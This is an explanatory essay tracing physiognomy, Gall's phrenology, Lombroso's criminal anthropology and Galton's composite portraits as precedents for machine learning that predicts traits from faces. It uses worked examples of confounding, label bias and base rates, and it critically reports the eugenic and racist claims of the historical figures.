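# Physiognomy, criminal anthropology and eugenics as precedents for algorithmic prediction from faces and behaviour

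## What physiognomy claims and how the inference runs

Physiognomy is the practice of inferring a person's lasting character or disposition from the shape of their face or body. It dates back at least to Babylon, where scholars read facial features as omens of a person's future. It became fashionable across Europe in the 1770s, and from then until the 1940s physiognomists, students of the skull, criminologists and eugenicists claimed to read character, criminality or human worth from outward signs. Most scientists now regard that work as pseudoscience. Since 2016, however, researchers have trained computer models to predict criminal convictions, sexual orientation and political views from photographs of faces. Critics such as Andrews, Smart and Birhane call this a revival of physiognomy (*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, 2024).

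Phrenologists inferred mental faculties from the shape of the skull, on the theory that each faculty has its own organ in the brain. Eugenics, which is often mentioned alongside phrenology, is a programme for improving a population by influencing who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton named it in 1883. A person could in principle practise physiognomy without supporting eugenics, or support eugenics without judging anyone by their face.

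Physiognomy and eugenics came together in practice because sorting a population into fit and unfit requires a way of telling people apart, and appearance is easy to inspect. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* (Jaeger, Evans and colleagues, 2025) dates this to the late nineteenth century. A British government report of 1898 encouraged teachers to identify "feeble-minded" children partly by whether they looked stupid or bright. Eugenicists catalogued racial differences in appearance to argue that some groups were inferior. In the same decades, the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso led a school of criminal anthropology, which sought the causes of crime in the bodies and minds of criminals.

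Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, in *On Physiognomy; Against the Physiognomists* (1778), used "physiognomy" only for reading permanent features and "pathognomy" for reading passing emotions. The distinction matters for anything involving photographs. A scowl is a sign of annoyance, and most people can read it. Someone who mistakes the scowl for a permanent feature of the face, and then for a trait of the person, has moved from pathognomy to physiognomy without noticing.

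### The inference in five steps

Whether the instrument is a pair of calipers or a neural network, the reasoning tends to take the same course:

1. Sort people into groups by a label, such as "convicted" and "not convicted".
2. Measure their outward signs.
3. Find a difference between the groups.
4. Read the difference as the mark of an inner trait.
5. Apply that reading to an individual.

Machine learning automates the middle step of this inference. Sublime (2024) explains in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* that engineers show a network a large set of labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained network, called a classifier when it sorts examples into categories, can then label cases outside the training set. Nobody has to decide beforehand that the nose or the jaw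 matters, but people still supply the labels and decide what to call the resulting pattern.

A hypothetical case shows where the reasoning can fail. A firm is losing stock to theft, so the owner collects photographs of 100 workers the firm dismissed for stealing and 100 it never dismissed, and checks each for a deep furrow between the eyebrows. Sixty of the dismissed workers have one, compared with 30 of the others. The owner concludes that a furrowed brow is a sign of a dishonest nature and decides to reject applicants who have one.

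Suppose first that the firm has a yard and an office. Yard workers squint into the sun all day, which furrows the brow, and they also work beside the stock, which gives them the chance to steal it. Broken down by workplace, the owner's photographs look like this:

| | Dismissed for theft | Never dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Yard workers with a furrow | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Office workers with a furrow | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
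| All workers with a furrow | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

In the yard 70 per cent of people have the furrow, and in the office 20 per cent do, whether or not they stole. The whole difference between thieves and others therefore comes from where they work. Workplace is a confounder, a third factor that produces or distorts an association between two others. A second batch of photographs from the same firm would show the same difference, so repeating the exercise would not expose the mistake. Andrews and colleagues can therefore accept that recent classifiers find robust patterns, and that these hold up on photographs outside the training data, while rejecting the researchers' interpretation of them.

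Even without the yard and the office, the inference can fail because of the label, which is the category someone attaches to each example. Here the label is "dismissed for theft", which is not the same as "dishonest". Suppose that furrowed and smooth-browed workers steal equally often, that theft is rare, and that three workers in ten have the furrow. The guards, however, think furrowed faces look shifty and search those workers three and a half times as often. That alone would give about 60 of every 100 dismissed workers a furrowed brow. An owner who counted furrows among them would be picking up the guards' prejudice. Psychologists would say that the measure lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not capture what it is named after. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a test for depression, whose makers have to show that it does not merely pick up a passing mood.

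Finally, even if the labels are perfect and the furrow is a real sign of dishonesty, with no confounders, the owner can still misjudge individuals because of the base rate, which is how common the trait is in the population being tested. Suppose 20 in 1,000 applicants would steal. The furrow appears on 60 per cent of those 20, or 12 people, and on 30 per cent of the 980 honest applicants, or 294 people. Of the 306 applicants the owner turns away, only about 4 in 100 would have stolen. Two in three furrowed faces in the original photographs belonged to thieves, but only because the owner had chosen thieves for half the collection.

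Even a much more accurate sign would not justify the verdict. If 90 per cent of thieves and only 10 per cent of honest people had the furrow, 18 of the 116 rejected applicants would be thieves, or about 16 in 100. Both versions of the sign carry some information, and even the weak one picks out a group with nearly twice the average risk. That may interest an insurer, who deals in averages, but it is a poor reason to tell a particular person that their face shows they are a thief.

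### Lavater's trained eye and Lichtenberg's reply

Eighteenth-century physiognomists made no such calculations. The most influential was Johann Caspar Lavater, a Swiss pastor who wrote *Physiognomic Fragments*, a lavishly illustrated work that he boasted was the most expensive book yet produced. It came out in four volumes between 1775 and 1778, according to the Mütter Museum's *CPP Curiosities*, and English editions kept appearing through the nineteenth century.

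Lavater defined physiognomy broadly, as the ability to recognise a person's inner nature from external appearance, and he ranked its practitioners. A natural physiognomist judges character correctly on a first impression. A scientific one can define and order the features that led to the judgement, and a philosophical one can explain the inner causes of those features. Lavater himself said little about such causes, and his book hardly contains a coherent theory.

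Lavater's work contains many pictures accompanied by verdicts on the people shown. Under an outline of Samuel Johnson, Lavater assured readers that even the most unpractised eye would see a capacious mind that was hard to deceive. Readers already knew who Johnson was. Another plate reproduced the painter Hans Holbein's Judas, and Lavater asked who could believe that an apostle ever looked like that. But Holbein had invented the face, presumably to look treacherous. In both cases the label came first, so no one had to judge the face without knowing the answer.

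Lavater also made the physiognomist very hard to challenge. He held that a true physiognomist must feel attraction or repulsion at the first sight of anybody, and must be well formed himself, since an ill-formed observer cannot judge beauty or goodness. On this view, a sceptic who failed to see what Lavater saw showed only that he lacked the gift. Lavater conceded that status, custom, possessions and clothes all conceal the person, but argued that people choose and arrange these things, so they too give grounds for inference. Clothes cannot test a reading, however, if a plain coat and a proud coat can both confirm it.

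His best argument was that everybody judges strangers by their faces every day, and that everyday language is full of phrases like "an honest look" and "an evil eye". He was right about the habit. Jaeger and colleagues report that people judge character from faces spontaneously and with some confidence, and that 52 per cent of a representative Dutch sample of 2,624 people believed at least somewhat in physiognomy, though the average score was barely above the midpoint of the scale. They also report that impressions of trustworthiness, intelligence and many other traits show little or no accuracy. The fact that everybody has the habit doesn't settle whether faces reveal character.

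Lichtenberg, an experimental physicist and satirist in Göttingen, published his reply in 1778. He accepted that everything leaves traces. The scratches on a tin plate record every meal eaten from it, and a pea shot into the Mediterranean must have some effect on the coast of China. He also accepted that the soul leaves marks on the body, but argued that this does not mean people can find them, because so many other things have left marks in the same place.

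He wrote that the body stands midway between the soul and the rest of the world and reflects both, so it shows inclinations and talents but also the effects of climate, illness, food and bad luck. He asked why physiognomists did not read a cold winter, dirty nappies or a careless nurse from the shape of a nose. He suspected that the regular features of the nobility came from gentler treatment in childhood and had nothing to do with superior minds. In modern terms, he had identified social rank as a confounder, since it affects both how a face grows and what people think of its owner.

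Lichtenberg objected most strongly that physiognomists had not explained how the face and character are connected. If a flat nose signifies malicious pleasure in other people's misfortunes, he asked, does a man acquire the vice when someone presses his nose flat? He admitted the example was crude but said he had chosen it carefully. To answer it, a physiognomist has to explain how the nose and the vice are connected. If the soul takes the shape of the body that contains it, changing the face ought to change the soul. If the soul shapes the body instead, the face ought to alter when the character does, but people improve or degenerate long after their bones have set. Lichtenberg also remarked that many clever men had become fools after falling on their heads, and that he would have liked to compare their silhouettes from before and after.

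Another objection to physiognomy came from weather forecasting. Academies had filled volumes with meteorological observations, yet nobody could say whether the sun would shine in two days' time. The weather is simpler than a person because it has no will, jealousy or love, so there was little reason to think anyone could predict how a person would behave from their profile.

Andrews and colleagues take this as an early insight into complex systems, in which small initial differences grow into large ones. Two-day weather forecasts have since become routine because people got closer to the mechanism that drives the weather, as Lichtenberg expected they would. His argument therefore works better as a statement of what a forecaster needs than as a proof that human conduct must stay unpredictable. It is also compatible with a weak statistical link between faces and character, which nobody in 1778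 had the means to look for and which would reveal little about a particular person.

Lavater saw that measurement might settle the matter. In his answer to Lichtenberg, he urged him to measure the foreheads of half a dozen people of known genius and compare them with those of known idiots. He predicted that a forehead with a short base for its height would belong to a fool. He also thought a mathematician could draw up a table of proportions that would fix the capacity of any skull, though he admitted that he could not do it himself. Lichtenberg had already asked for a fairer comparison, one that did not set a well-educated man beside the village blockhead. Lavater saw no problem with such a comparison, since he held that no education can alter the arch of a skull. But schooling affects who gets a reputation for genius, even if it leaves the skull unchanged, and his reply does not address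 this.

Galen was already asking physiognomists for causes in the second century. He was a Greek physician whose work dominated European medicine until the seventeenth century, and he granted that physiognomists had learned something from experience. They had noticed, or thought they had, that men with hairy chests were hot-tempered and men with hairy thighs were lecherous. Andrews and colleagues quote his complaint: "But they still do not add the cause." Galen thought a natural scientist should look for the cause as well.

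As a general rule, this is too strict. Andrews and colleagues themselves give the counterexample of Newton, who worked out gravitation from observation and could not run experiments on the planets. Physicians have also used effective remedies for generations before anyone knew why they worked. An association can be real even if its cause is unknown, but its discoverer has no way of knowing when it will stop holding. The owner of the invented firm could predict dismissals from furrows for years, but the predictions would fail once the firm put a roof over the yard.

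### Gall's organs of the mind

Neither complaint quite fits phrenology, because its founder did offer a cause. Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), a successful private physician in Vienna, traced the idea to his youth, when he noticed that schoolmates with a good memory for words often had bulging eyes. According to *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology*, he inferred that a region at the front of the brain must serve verbal memory. He reasoned that if one ability showed on the outside of the head, the others should too.

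By 1798 he had turned this into a chain of premises, which van Wyhe (2002) sets out in full in *The authority of human nature*. Gall held that aptitudes and tendencies are inborn and seated in the brain. They vary independently, so each must have its own place, or organ, there. The development of these organs shapes the brain, and the brain shapes the skull from infancy to old age. An examiner can therefore read a person's aptitudes by looking at the head or feeling it. Gall eventually settled on 27 faculties. He called the system the doctrine of the skull, and later the physiology of the brain. An English physician, Thomas Forster, coined the word "phrenology" in 1815, and Gall did not like it.

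Lavater relied on feeling to infer inner traits from outward differences. Gall broke the inference into claims that an anatomist could check one at a time, and some could be true even if others were false. The brain might well have specialised regions while the outside of the skull gave no clue to their size. In that case, reading heads would fail even though the theory of mind survived. Gall's contemporaries understood that he was taking a position in arguing for specialised regions, because the prevailing view, which came from the physiologist Albrecht von Haller, was that the brain acted as a whole.

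Two accounts of Gall's theory differ on how early it began, but both place it before the dissections that might have supported it. The encyclopedia entry *Gall, Franz Joseph* dates the theory's basic principles to a book of 1791 and its main argument to 1798, two years before he undertook detailed dissection. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* finds in the 1791 book only a brief allusion to additional faculties and nothing about skulls. Although he had an explicit theory, Gall presented himself as simply following nature and his opponents as speculators.

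Van Wyhe reports that the collection Gall used as evidence held 300 human skulls and 120 plaster casts by 1802, and that the Viennese minister of police had helped him obtain a large number of skulls from criminals. Gall wanted extreme cases, people notable for bravery, cunning or cold-blooded murder, because he assumed that an outstanding quality must have left an outstanding bump. He derived faculties of murder and larceny from the inmates of prisons and asylums and from his own patients. He therefore treated a conviction for theft as evidence of an inborn organ of theft, without allowing for hunger, bad company or a mistaken court.

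Some labels were even less rigorous, because phrenologists assumed a trait from a stereotype about a group instead of measuring it. *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (2018) describes how they located an organ of sexual feeling by probing the heads of "emotional" young women and recent widows. For an organ of combativeness, they looked for flat places on the heads of "Hindoos and Ceylonese", whom they took to be peaceable.

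An older journal article, *Phrenology and Character*, identifies the flaw in how Gall handled his specimens. He would choose a person with a strong characteristic, look for a prominence on the skull, guess that it was the organ of that characteristic, and then add further cases that agreed. Logicians call this the method of agreement. According to the article, he never checked it against the method of difference, which compares cases that are alike except in the feature at issue. To learn whether bulging eyes go with a good memory, one also has to count the boys with bulging eyes and poor memories, and the boys with good memories and ordinary eyes. Gall kept gathering confirmations for the rest of his life, and van Wyhe finds that he made no substantial change to his system after the 1790s.

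## Lombroso's born criminal, 1876 to 1909

Unlike Gall, Cesare Lombroso (1835–1909) at least sometimes collected figures on people outside prison. He measured soldiers as a young army doctor and patients as a psychiatrist before he turned to convicts. He came to believe that the most dangerous offenders were cases of atavism, the supposed reappearance of traits from an earlier stage of evolution. He set out the theory in *Criminal Man*, which grew from one slim volume in 1876 to four by the fifth edition of 1896–97. The historians Mary Gibson and Nicole Hahn Rafter translated long extracts from all five editions in 2006.

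### The skull of Giuseppe Villella

During his final illness, Lombroso wrote an introduction to *Criminal Man* (1911), his daughter Gina Lombroso-Ferrero's English summary of his work, in which he described how the idea had come to him. He had known a famous brigand named Villella, who could climb mountains with a sheep on his shoulders and who boasted of his crimes. When Villella died, Lombroso carried out the post-mortem and found a hollow at the back of the skull, like the one in rodents, where most people have a ridge. He wrote that this was "not merely an idea, but a revelation", and he concluded at once that the criminal was a throwback to primitive humanity and lower animals.

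Much of this story is wrong. According to *Il cranio, il sindaco, l'ingegnere, il giudice e il comico* (Montaldo 2012), Villella was seriously ill when he reached the main hospital in Pavia from the nearby prison, and the autopsy took place on 16 August 1864. A hospital attendant prepared the skull, and Lombroso kept it in his private collection for six years before he saw anything remarkable in it. *Lombrosian Creatures* (Leporiere 2023) adds that Lombroso did not perform the autopsy, had no chance to question Villella, and deliberately left out the delay. Lombroso examined the skull in December 1870, and *How the Median Occipital Fossa Became Aymara* (Milicia 2025) dates his first paper on it to 12 January 1871. His early papers explained the hollow as "arrested development" and did not use the word atavism. Anatomists already knew of the hollow, which they called the median occipital fossa,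 but the connection with crime was new.

The Museo per la Storia dell'Università di Pavia describes the famous brigand as a farmer suspected of banditry, with three sentences for theft. He was born in 1801 or 1802, so he died in his early sixties, but Lombroso's table of skulls gives his age as 70. The accompanying text lists him among men whose skull joints were still open at 75 or 80.

Lombroso's introduction also contains a more believable account, in which his ideas grew from a series of impressions, starting in 1864 with the tattoos of badly behaved soldiers, rather than from a single moment. Embellishing the story of a discovery does not make the discovery false, but it matters more whether the hollow has anything to do with crime. In a separate study of 56 criminals' skulls, Lombroso found it in 13. More than three-quarters therefore lacked it, and the rate means little without the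 rate among other people. The Museo Lombroso in Turin, in its text for *Room 4* on atavism, now places the hollow within ordinary individual variation.

### Which bodies he measured

Lombroso began with skulls, assembling 66 for the first edition from museums and private collections, including 18 from a doctor's collection at the prison in Alessandria and 12 from his own. He measured them and counted departures from normal form, which he later called anomalies. He reported that 92 per cent had a jutting lower face, 25 per cent a receding forehead and 20 per cent a large jaw. He gave no matching percentages for the skulls of law-abiding Italians, though he said the anomalies recalled other races and prehistoric man.

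Lombroso's count of abnormally small heads depended heavily on his choice of cutoff. He treated a circumference of 520 millimetres as normal and 510 as abnormally small, which made 39 of 65 skulls abnormal. Nineteen of those measured exactly 510, so a cutoff one centimetre lower would have reduced the count to 20.

He then studied 832 living prisoners, with help from prison directors and doctors. He compared their weight with that of 1,331 soldiers, and some other features with those of asylum patients. The prisoners were taller than the soldiers in several regions and heavier in most, which he attributed partly to the number of robbers and murderers among them. He gave no figure for jug ears among soldiers. He found them on 28 per cent of prisoners overall, but on 47 per cent of Sicilian prisoners and only 9 per cent of Sardinian ones. Such a wide gap among convicts suggests that local ancestry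 affected ear shape, or that doctors in different prisons judged jug ears differently.

By the third edition, in 1884, critics were mocking Lombroso's school for failing to find a single anomaly that all born criminals shared. He answered that anyone with five or more anomalies belonged to the "full criminal type". He still held that even one anomaly marked an offender as constitutionally flawed.

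A threshold of five anomalies is meaningful only if the examiner fixes the list of features in advance, because each addition to the list makes it easier to classify someone as the criminal type. Suppose each anomaly occurs in 15 per cent of ordinary people, independently of the others. If a doctor checks 20 features, about 17 ordinary people in 100 will have at least five anomalies, rising to about 48 in 100 if the doctor checks 30. Leporiere notes that it is hard to draw up a complete list of Lombroso's signs because he kept turning to new ones, and at times he even counted tattoos.

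### Hair colour in soldiers and prisoners

One of Lombroso's better comparisons was of hair colour in 390 prisoners and 868 soldiers from the same regions. The table below gives his percentages for black and brown hair, with totals that also include blond and red.

| Region | Black: soldiers | Black: prisoners | Brown: soldiers | Brown: prisoners | All colours: soldiers | All colours: prisoners |
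|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicily | 25 | 54 | 51 | 41 | 93 | 98 |
| Calabria | 20 | 33 | 39 | 50 | 74 | 83 |
| Naples | 28 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Central Italy | 20 | 33 | 56 | 66 | 98 | 109 |
| Piedmont | 13 | 35 | 47 | 35 | 94 | 99 |
| Lombardy | 16 | 33 | 38 | 33 | 86 | 99 |

Black hair is more common among the prisoners in all six regions. If the two groups were alike, and each region were equally likely to show more black hair in either group, the chance of the prisoners leading in all six would be 1 in 64. Lombroso also compared the groups within each region, so the result cannot simply reflect a surplus of dark-haired southerners in prison. The owner of the invented firm failed to separate his yard and office workers in this way.

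The figures, however, are incomplete and inconsistent. Lombroso gives no hair colour for about a quarter of the Calabrian soldiers, and if most of them had black hair, the Calabrian result would reverse. The percentages for the prisoners of central Italy add up to 109. He does not say how many men came from each region, so the Lombard prisoners, at 33 per cent for each of three colours, could be as few as three men. He also writes that the 390 prisoners came from Emilia, the Marches and the south, which leaves the rows for Piedmont and Lombardy unexplained.

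Even clean figures would have other explanations. Soldiers are mostly young, while prisoners can be any age, and fair hair often darkens as people grow up. Army and prison doctors may also have drawn the line between brown and black differently. Soldiers are an even worse comparison for features such as skulls and limbs, because armies reject many recruits with visible defects.

Even a real difference in hair colour would not identify criminals. Suppose one Sicilian man in 100 was a criminal and the Sicilian row of Lombroso's hair table was exactly right. Among 10,000 men, 54 criminals and 2,475 others would have black hair, so about 2 in 100 black-haired men would be criminals. Lombroso also concluded from hair, skin, skulls and jaws together that European criminals bore a strong racial resemblance to Australian Aborigines and "Mongols", though his hair table includes nobody from either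 group.

Later researchers used better comparisons, and some of the differences shrank. Havelock Ellis, who was sympathetic to the field, introduced it to English readers in *The Criminal* (1890). He thought that criminals' heads were probably of average size, with an excess of both small and large ones. He particularly admired the Turin prison surgeon Antonio Marro, who in 1887 published examinations of more than 500 prisoners and over 100 "normal persons". Ellis also reported that Moritz Benedikt, a Viennese professor, had found an extra fold in criminals' brains and likened it to the brains of carnivores, but that other anatomists had found similar anomalies in normal people, though less often.

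### Five editions

In 1876 Lombroso treated criminals as a single group and attributed their crimes mainly to atavism. Two years later he set apart criminals of passion, such as jealous husbands and political rebels, who usually lacked the anomalies. In 1884 he adopted the phrase "born criminal" from his follower Enrico Ferri, a professor of penal law, and estimated that 40 per cent of offenders were of this kind. The 1884 edition also added disease to atavism as a cause, which let him count a malformation as evidence whether he traced it to remote ancestors or to a father's drinking.

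The 1889 edition added epilepsy, including a "hidden" form without physical symptoms, and the occasional criminal, whom circumstances or temptation push into crime. By the fifth edition the share of born criminals had fallen to 35 per cent, and *Crime: Its Causes and Remedies*, an English version of part of that edition, gave 33 per cent. Gibson and Rafter attribute the reduction to pressure from critics. They also point out that Lombroso had written of multiple causes from the start, and that textbooks wrongly describe his theory as purely biological.

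These changes made the theory more realistic, but they also let Lombroso explain every possible result. He could class a convict with many anomalies as a born criminal, and one with few or none as a criminal of passion or a "pseudocriminal" (a type of occasional criminal). People who never broke the law could be "latent criminals", whose malicious instincts had found another outlet.

Vincenzo Verzeni, a young farmer, stood trial in 1873 for murdering two women, and Lombroso examined him as an expert for the defence. He found only three skull anomalies, which he admitted mattered little, and a face like that of any healthy man from the Bergamo countryside. After the trial Verzeni reportedly confessed to drinking a victim's blood, and Lombroso declared him a throwback to cannibalism. Lombroso used the crime as evidence of atavism because Verzeni's body lacked the signs the theory predicted.

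Splitting a category is often good science. Doctors made progress by separating malaria from typhoid because they could tell the two apart in a new patient before they knew whether the patient would survive. Lombroso, however, usually chose a person's category after he knew both the crime and the face. To test his scheme, he would have had to classify people before learning about their conduct.

The claim that anomalies are more common in prisoners than in comparable people outside prison could still be tested throughout this period. However many subtypes of criminal there were, a large group of born criminals should raise the average number of anomalies for prisoners as a whole. Charles Goring tested the claim on English convicts in 1913.

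### Lombroso's case for facts

Lombroso was reacting against a legal tradition dating back to Cesare Beccaria, whose 1764 treatise called for punishment in proportion to the crime. In the preface to the first edition of *Criminal Man*, Lombroso complained that judges treated an offence as an isolated incident in a person's life, although 30, 55 or even 80 per cent of offenders reoffended. He thought legislators assumed free will and ignored the psychiatrists and prison staff who knew offenders at first hand. He wrote that anthropology "needs numbers, not isolated, generic descriptions", and proposed to leave philosophy aside and examine criminals directly, comparing them with the healthy and the insane.

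Lombroso had a point about sentencing, because a judge who wants to protect the public needs some idea of who will offend again, and a fixed scale of penalties doesn't provide one. He had already argued that psychiatrists should study the patient instead of the disease, and colleagues had laughed at him for trying to make psychiatry experimental. Because he insisted on looking for the causes of crime, he also recommended street lighting, divorce and land reform as ways to prevent it.

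Lombroso's findings depended on his assumptions, however. To call a jaw or an ear an anomaly, he needed a prior idea of what was normal, and to call it atavistic he needed a theory about ancestors. He was also careless about evidence. Gibson and Rafter, who came to respect his curiosity and range, find that he gave proverbs, anecdotes and paintings the same weight as measurements. An Italian critic, Napoleone Colajanni, compared his indiscriminate collecting to the order given at the massacre of St Bartholomew to kill everyone, since God would know his own.

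### The Paris dispute of 1889

Historians disagree about the theory's early reception. Knepper (2021) argues in *Laughing at Lombroso* that few people thought much of it even when it was new. Montaldo says it quickly won over a public alarmed by crime, and Ellis compared the book's influence to that of Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Almost no one opposed the idea of the born criminal at the first International Congress of Criminal Anthropology, which Lombroso hosted in Rome in 1885. The idea met far more opposition at the second congress, in Paris in August 1889.

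By then French critics had been disputing Lombroso's theory for several years. Gabriel Tarde, an examining magistrate, had pointed out in *La criminalité comparée* (1886) that women shared many of the traits Lombroso called primitive, yet committed far less crime than men. He also suggested that a criminal type, if there was one, might be comparable to the physical type of any other occupation. The anthropologist Paul Topinard complained in 1887 that Lombroso had settled on his conclusion first and then looked for proofs, like a lawyer who ends up persuading himself. Topinard added that the criminal portraits looked like his own friends.

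Léonce Manouvrier, another anthropologist, addressed the problem of comparison at the congress. He argued that crime is a legal and social category, so there is no reason to expect an anatomical trait to separate criminals from other people. Prisoners are also only the offenders who were caught, and many people outside prison have done similar things. The label "dismissed for theft" has the same weakness, since it covers only the thefts that guards discovered.

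To settle the matter, Raffaele Garofalo, a jurist and ally of Lombroso, proposed that a commission of seven, including Lombroso and Manouvrier, examine at least 100 criminals and 100 honest people and report to the next congress, in Brussels in 1892. The commission never made the comparison. Manouvrier told the Brussels congress that nobody had yet worked out how to choose the two groups, since a clean record does not prove that a person is honest. Lombroso and his Italian colleagues stayed away, arguing that without the promised study there were no new facts to discuss.

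Manouvrier's difficulty was real, but even an imperfect comparison could have detected a difference as large as the one Lombroso claimed, though it could not have explained the cause. Suppose 40 per cent of criminals and 10 per cent of honest people had the full type, and 10 of the 100 "honest" people were undetected criminals. The "honest" group would then have a rate of 13 per cent, still far below 40.

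Gibson and Rafter cite historians who think French hostility to Lombroso owed more to patriotism than to substance, because the French school also believed in inherited degeneration and differed mainly in giving the social environment a larger role. Patriotism may explain why the French were so keen to attack Lombroso, but his work still lacked a comparison group.

### Courts, prisons and anarchists

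Lombroso wanted judges to fit the penalty to the type of criminal. According to Twill's *Criminal Man* (2024), a review with extracts from Gibson and Rafter's introduction, an occasional criminal might get a fine, a reprimand or a suspended sentence, while a born criminal would go to a special prison for life. Two people who committed the same theft could receive very different sentences if an expert classified them differently. Lombroso opposed the death penalty in 1876 but later supported it for born criminals who repeatedly committed bloody crimes and for members of gangs that threatened the state. He defended it by appealing to the struggle for existence in nature, although Italy had abolished it in the criminal code of 1889.

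Lombroso also advised on criminal cases. Little recounts one in which a man had sexually assaulted and infected a three-year-old girl, and Lombroso boasted that he immediately picked the culprit from six suspects. His reasons included an obscene tattoo and a "sinister physiognomy". Since the attacker had passed on an infection, a medical examination could have given investigators a lead without any theory about faces.

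The doctrine spread widely. *The New School of Criminal Anthropology*, an address to the Anthropological Society of Washington in April 1891, introduced it to an American audience with the warning that the criminal "breeds criminals". Lombroso credited Americans with putting his school's ideas into practice through probation, juvenile courts and the reformatory at Elmira, New York.

The politics of Lombroso's school were hard to classify. Lombroso was a socialist and a Jew, and he wrote an early attack on antisemitism. His followers in Italy remained influential well into the fascist period, and an American sociologist who visited in 1936 was amazed by their loyalty to him. In 1939, Montaldo reports, the fascist jurist Giuseppe Maggiore rejected the school because it could not provide a racial basis for criminal law.

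According to Shantz, Lombroso thought the study of political criminals' faces was perhaps the most practical application of his science. In *The Physiognomy of the Anarchists*, an 1891 article in *The Monist*, he reported on 100 anarchists arrested in Turin on 1 May. He found the criminal type in 34 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent of 280 ordinary prisoners in the same city. With groups of this size, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. More importantly, he gave no figure for Turin residents who had not been arrested, so nobody can tell whether his method would have found a higher, lower or similar percentage among them.

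Lombroso also studied photographs of 43 Chicago anarchists, with help from a book that he admitted was "very partial". He did not think they were true criminals, but in *Physiognomy of the Anarchists, Part 2*, he wrote that they had inherited signs of degeneration common to criminals and the insane. As evidence of such inheritance, he cited Abraham Lincoln's assassin, John Wilkes Booth, whose father was called Junius Brutus and had named his son after a revolutionist.

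Lombroso returned to the subject in an 1897 essay, where he quoted a magistrate who said he had never seen an anarchist who was not crippled, hunchbacked or lopsided in the face. But Lombroso conceded that the face of Auguste Vaillant, who had thrown a bomb into the French Chamber of Deputies in 1893, was "not at all that of a criminal", except perhaps for one feature.

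## Galton, Pearson and the measurement of correlation, 1877 to 1911

Lombroso judged faces by eye and had no standard way of stating how closely a feature was associated with crime. In England, Francis Galton worked on both problems. In 1877 he proposed a photographic method for finding the typical face of a group, and in 1888 he introduced a number to express how closely two measurements vary together. The mathematician Karl Pearson (1857–1936) supplied the formula statisticians still use to calculate it. Galton, Pearson and the zoologist Raphael Weldon founded biometry, the statistical study of living things.

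### Eight faces on one plate

Galton had a large collection of convicts' photographs from Sir Edmund Du Cane, the director of English prisons. The prints were about the same size and showed the men in much the same position. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had suggested tracing faces on transparent paper and laying the tracings over one another. Galton preferred to average the faces with a camera, and he described his procedure to the Anthropological Institute in April 1878 in *Composite Portraits, Made by Combining Those of Many Different Persons*.

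Galton pricked two holes in each photograph so that the eyes lined up when he hung the photographs in a stack on two pins. He then photographed each portrait in turn on the same plate, capping the lens while he removed the front one. If one portrait needed an exposure of 80 seconds and the stack held eight, he gave each portrait ten seconds. A line shared by all eight faces got the full 80 seconds and came out sharp and dark, while a scar on one face got ten seconds and left little trace. The more the faces differed, the wider the outline blurred. Galton compared the outline to shots on a target, which lie thickest near the bull's-eye.

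Galton praised the composite portrait for its "mechanical precision". He thought that even the best artists form their idea of a type from the few cases that have struck them, so no two agree. His own wood engraver accidentally provided an example. Asked to copy a composite of three faces, he produced an exact likeness of one of them, whose photograph he had never seen.

But only the averaging was precise. Galton still chose whose photographs to include, and he pointed out that an operator could double the weight of one portrait by doubling its exposure. He also called agreement between different batches of portraits "a perfect test of truth in all statistical conclusions". Such agreement guards against a fluke in one batch, but not against a confounder such as the workplace in the invented firm.

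The first composites combined photographs of men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery, and the resulting faces were much better looking than the men's own. Galton wrote that the "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared and that a common humanity had prevailed. He decided that the pictures showed "not the criminal, but the man who is liable to fall into crime".

His next sentence makes that reading hard to sustain. He explained that all composites are better looking than their components because averaging removes each face's irregularities. The same would have happened with eight men who were not criminals. He needed a composite of similar men without convictions to learn anything about criminals, and he did not show one. His other composites combined pairs of faces, which he had picked to show how easily two faces blend.

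Du Cane, who spoke in the discussion, had hoped for more. He said that if criminals shared a distinguishing feature, it would come out in a clear line, and he would infer that their tendency to crime was "born or bred in them". Another speaker, Hyde Clarke, replied that an average is artificial and that this one had eliminated the criminal characteristics. Decades later, Pearson wrote in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* that Galton should have used the result as an argument that "the criminal is not a distinct physical type".

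Pearson's argument works against the theory that violent criminals share a particular feature, such as a heavy jaw, because a shared feature would have survived the averaging. It works less well against Lombroso's scheme of 1884, in which any five anomalies made a man the full criminal type. If each of the eight convicts had five anomalies and no two convicts shared one, each anomaly would get only ten of the 80 seconds of exposure and would fade. The composite would then look like an ordinary man even though all eight faces were unusual. Only counting anomalies in both convicts and comparable people could detect such a difference.

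Pearson also still saw value in composite photographs. He believed that they showed a marked type when the subjects belonged to a physically distinct race, and he gave the Jews as his example.

Galton soon used composites to support eugenics. In *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883) he printed a composite of men from the Royal Engineers and found in it "considerable vigour, resolution, intelligence, and frankness". The army had chosen these men for their bodily and mental qualities, and Galton included only a selection of the 36 privates whose photographs he had. He thought the face gave a clue to how the English race might be improved, by encouraging people near the central type to breed and restraining those far from it.

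For contrast, Galton included composites of two of the "coarse and low types of face" found among criminals. Five years earlier he had seen common humanity in composites from the same prison collection. He knew whose faces he was looking at, as Lavater's readers did when they judged Samuel Johnson's face.

### From prison measurements to a single number

Another problem involving criminals, how to identify repeat offenders, helped lead Galton to correlation. The French official Alphonse Bertillon identified them from a set of body measurements, an early form of biometrics. His system worked best if the measurements varied independently. If tall men nearly always have long forearms, a clerk who knows a man's height learns little more by measuring his forearm. Galton suspected that Bertillon's measurements were related in this way and wanted to know how closely. In an 1889 address, which Pearson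 reprints in part, Galton recalled that when he began to tabulate the data he found he "had unconsciously explored the very same ground before".

Galton had studied heredity since the mid-1870s, first in the sizes of sweet peas and later in the heights of parents and children. The children of very tall parents are usually tall, but on average less exceptional than their parents, and Galton could draw a line showing how far the children's heights followed their parents'. Pearson explains that Galton was held up because the slope of such a line depends on the units of the two measurements, so it cannot serve as a general measure of how closely they are related. The solution was to express each measurement in units of its own variability.

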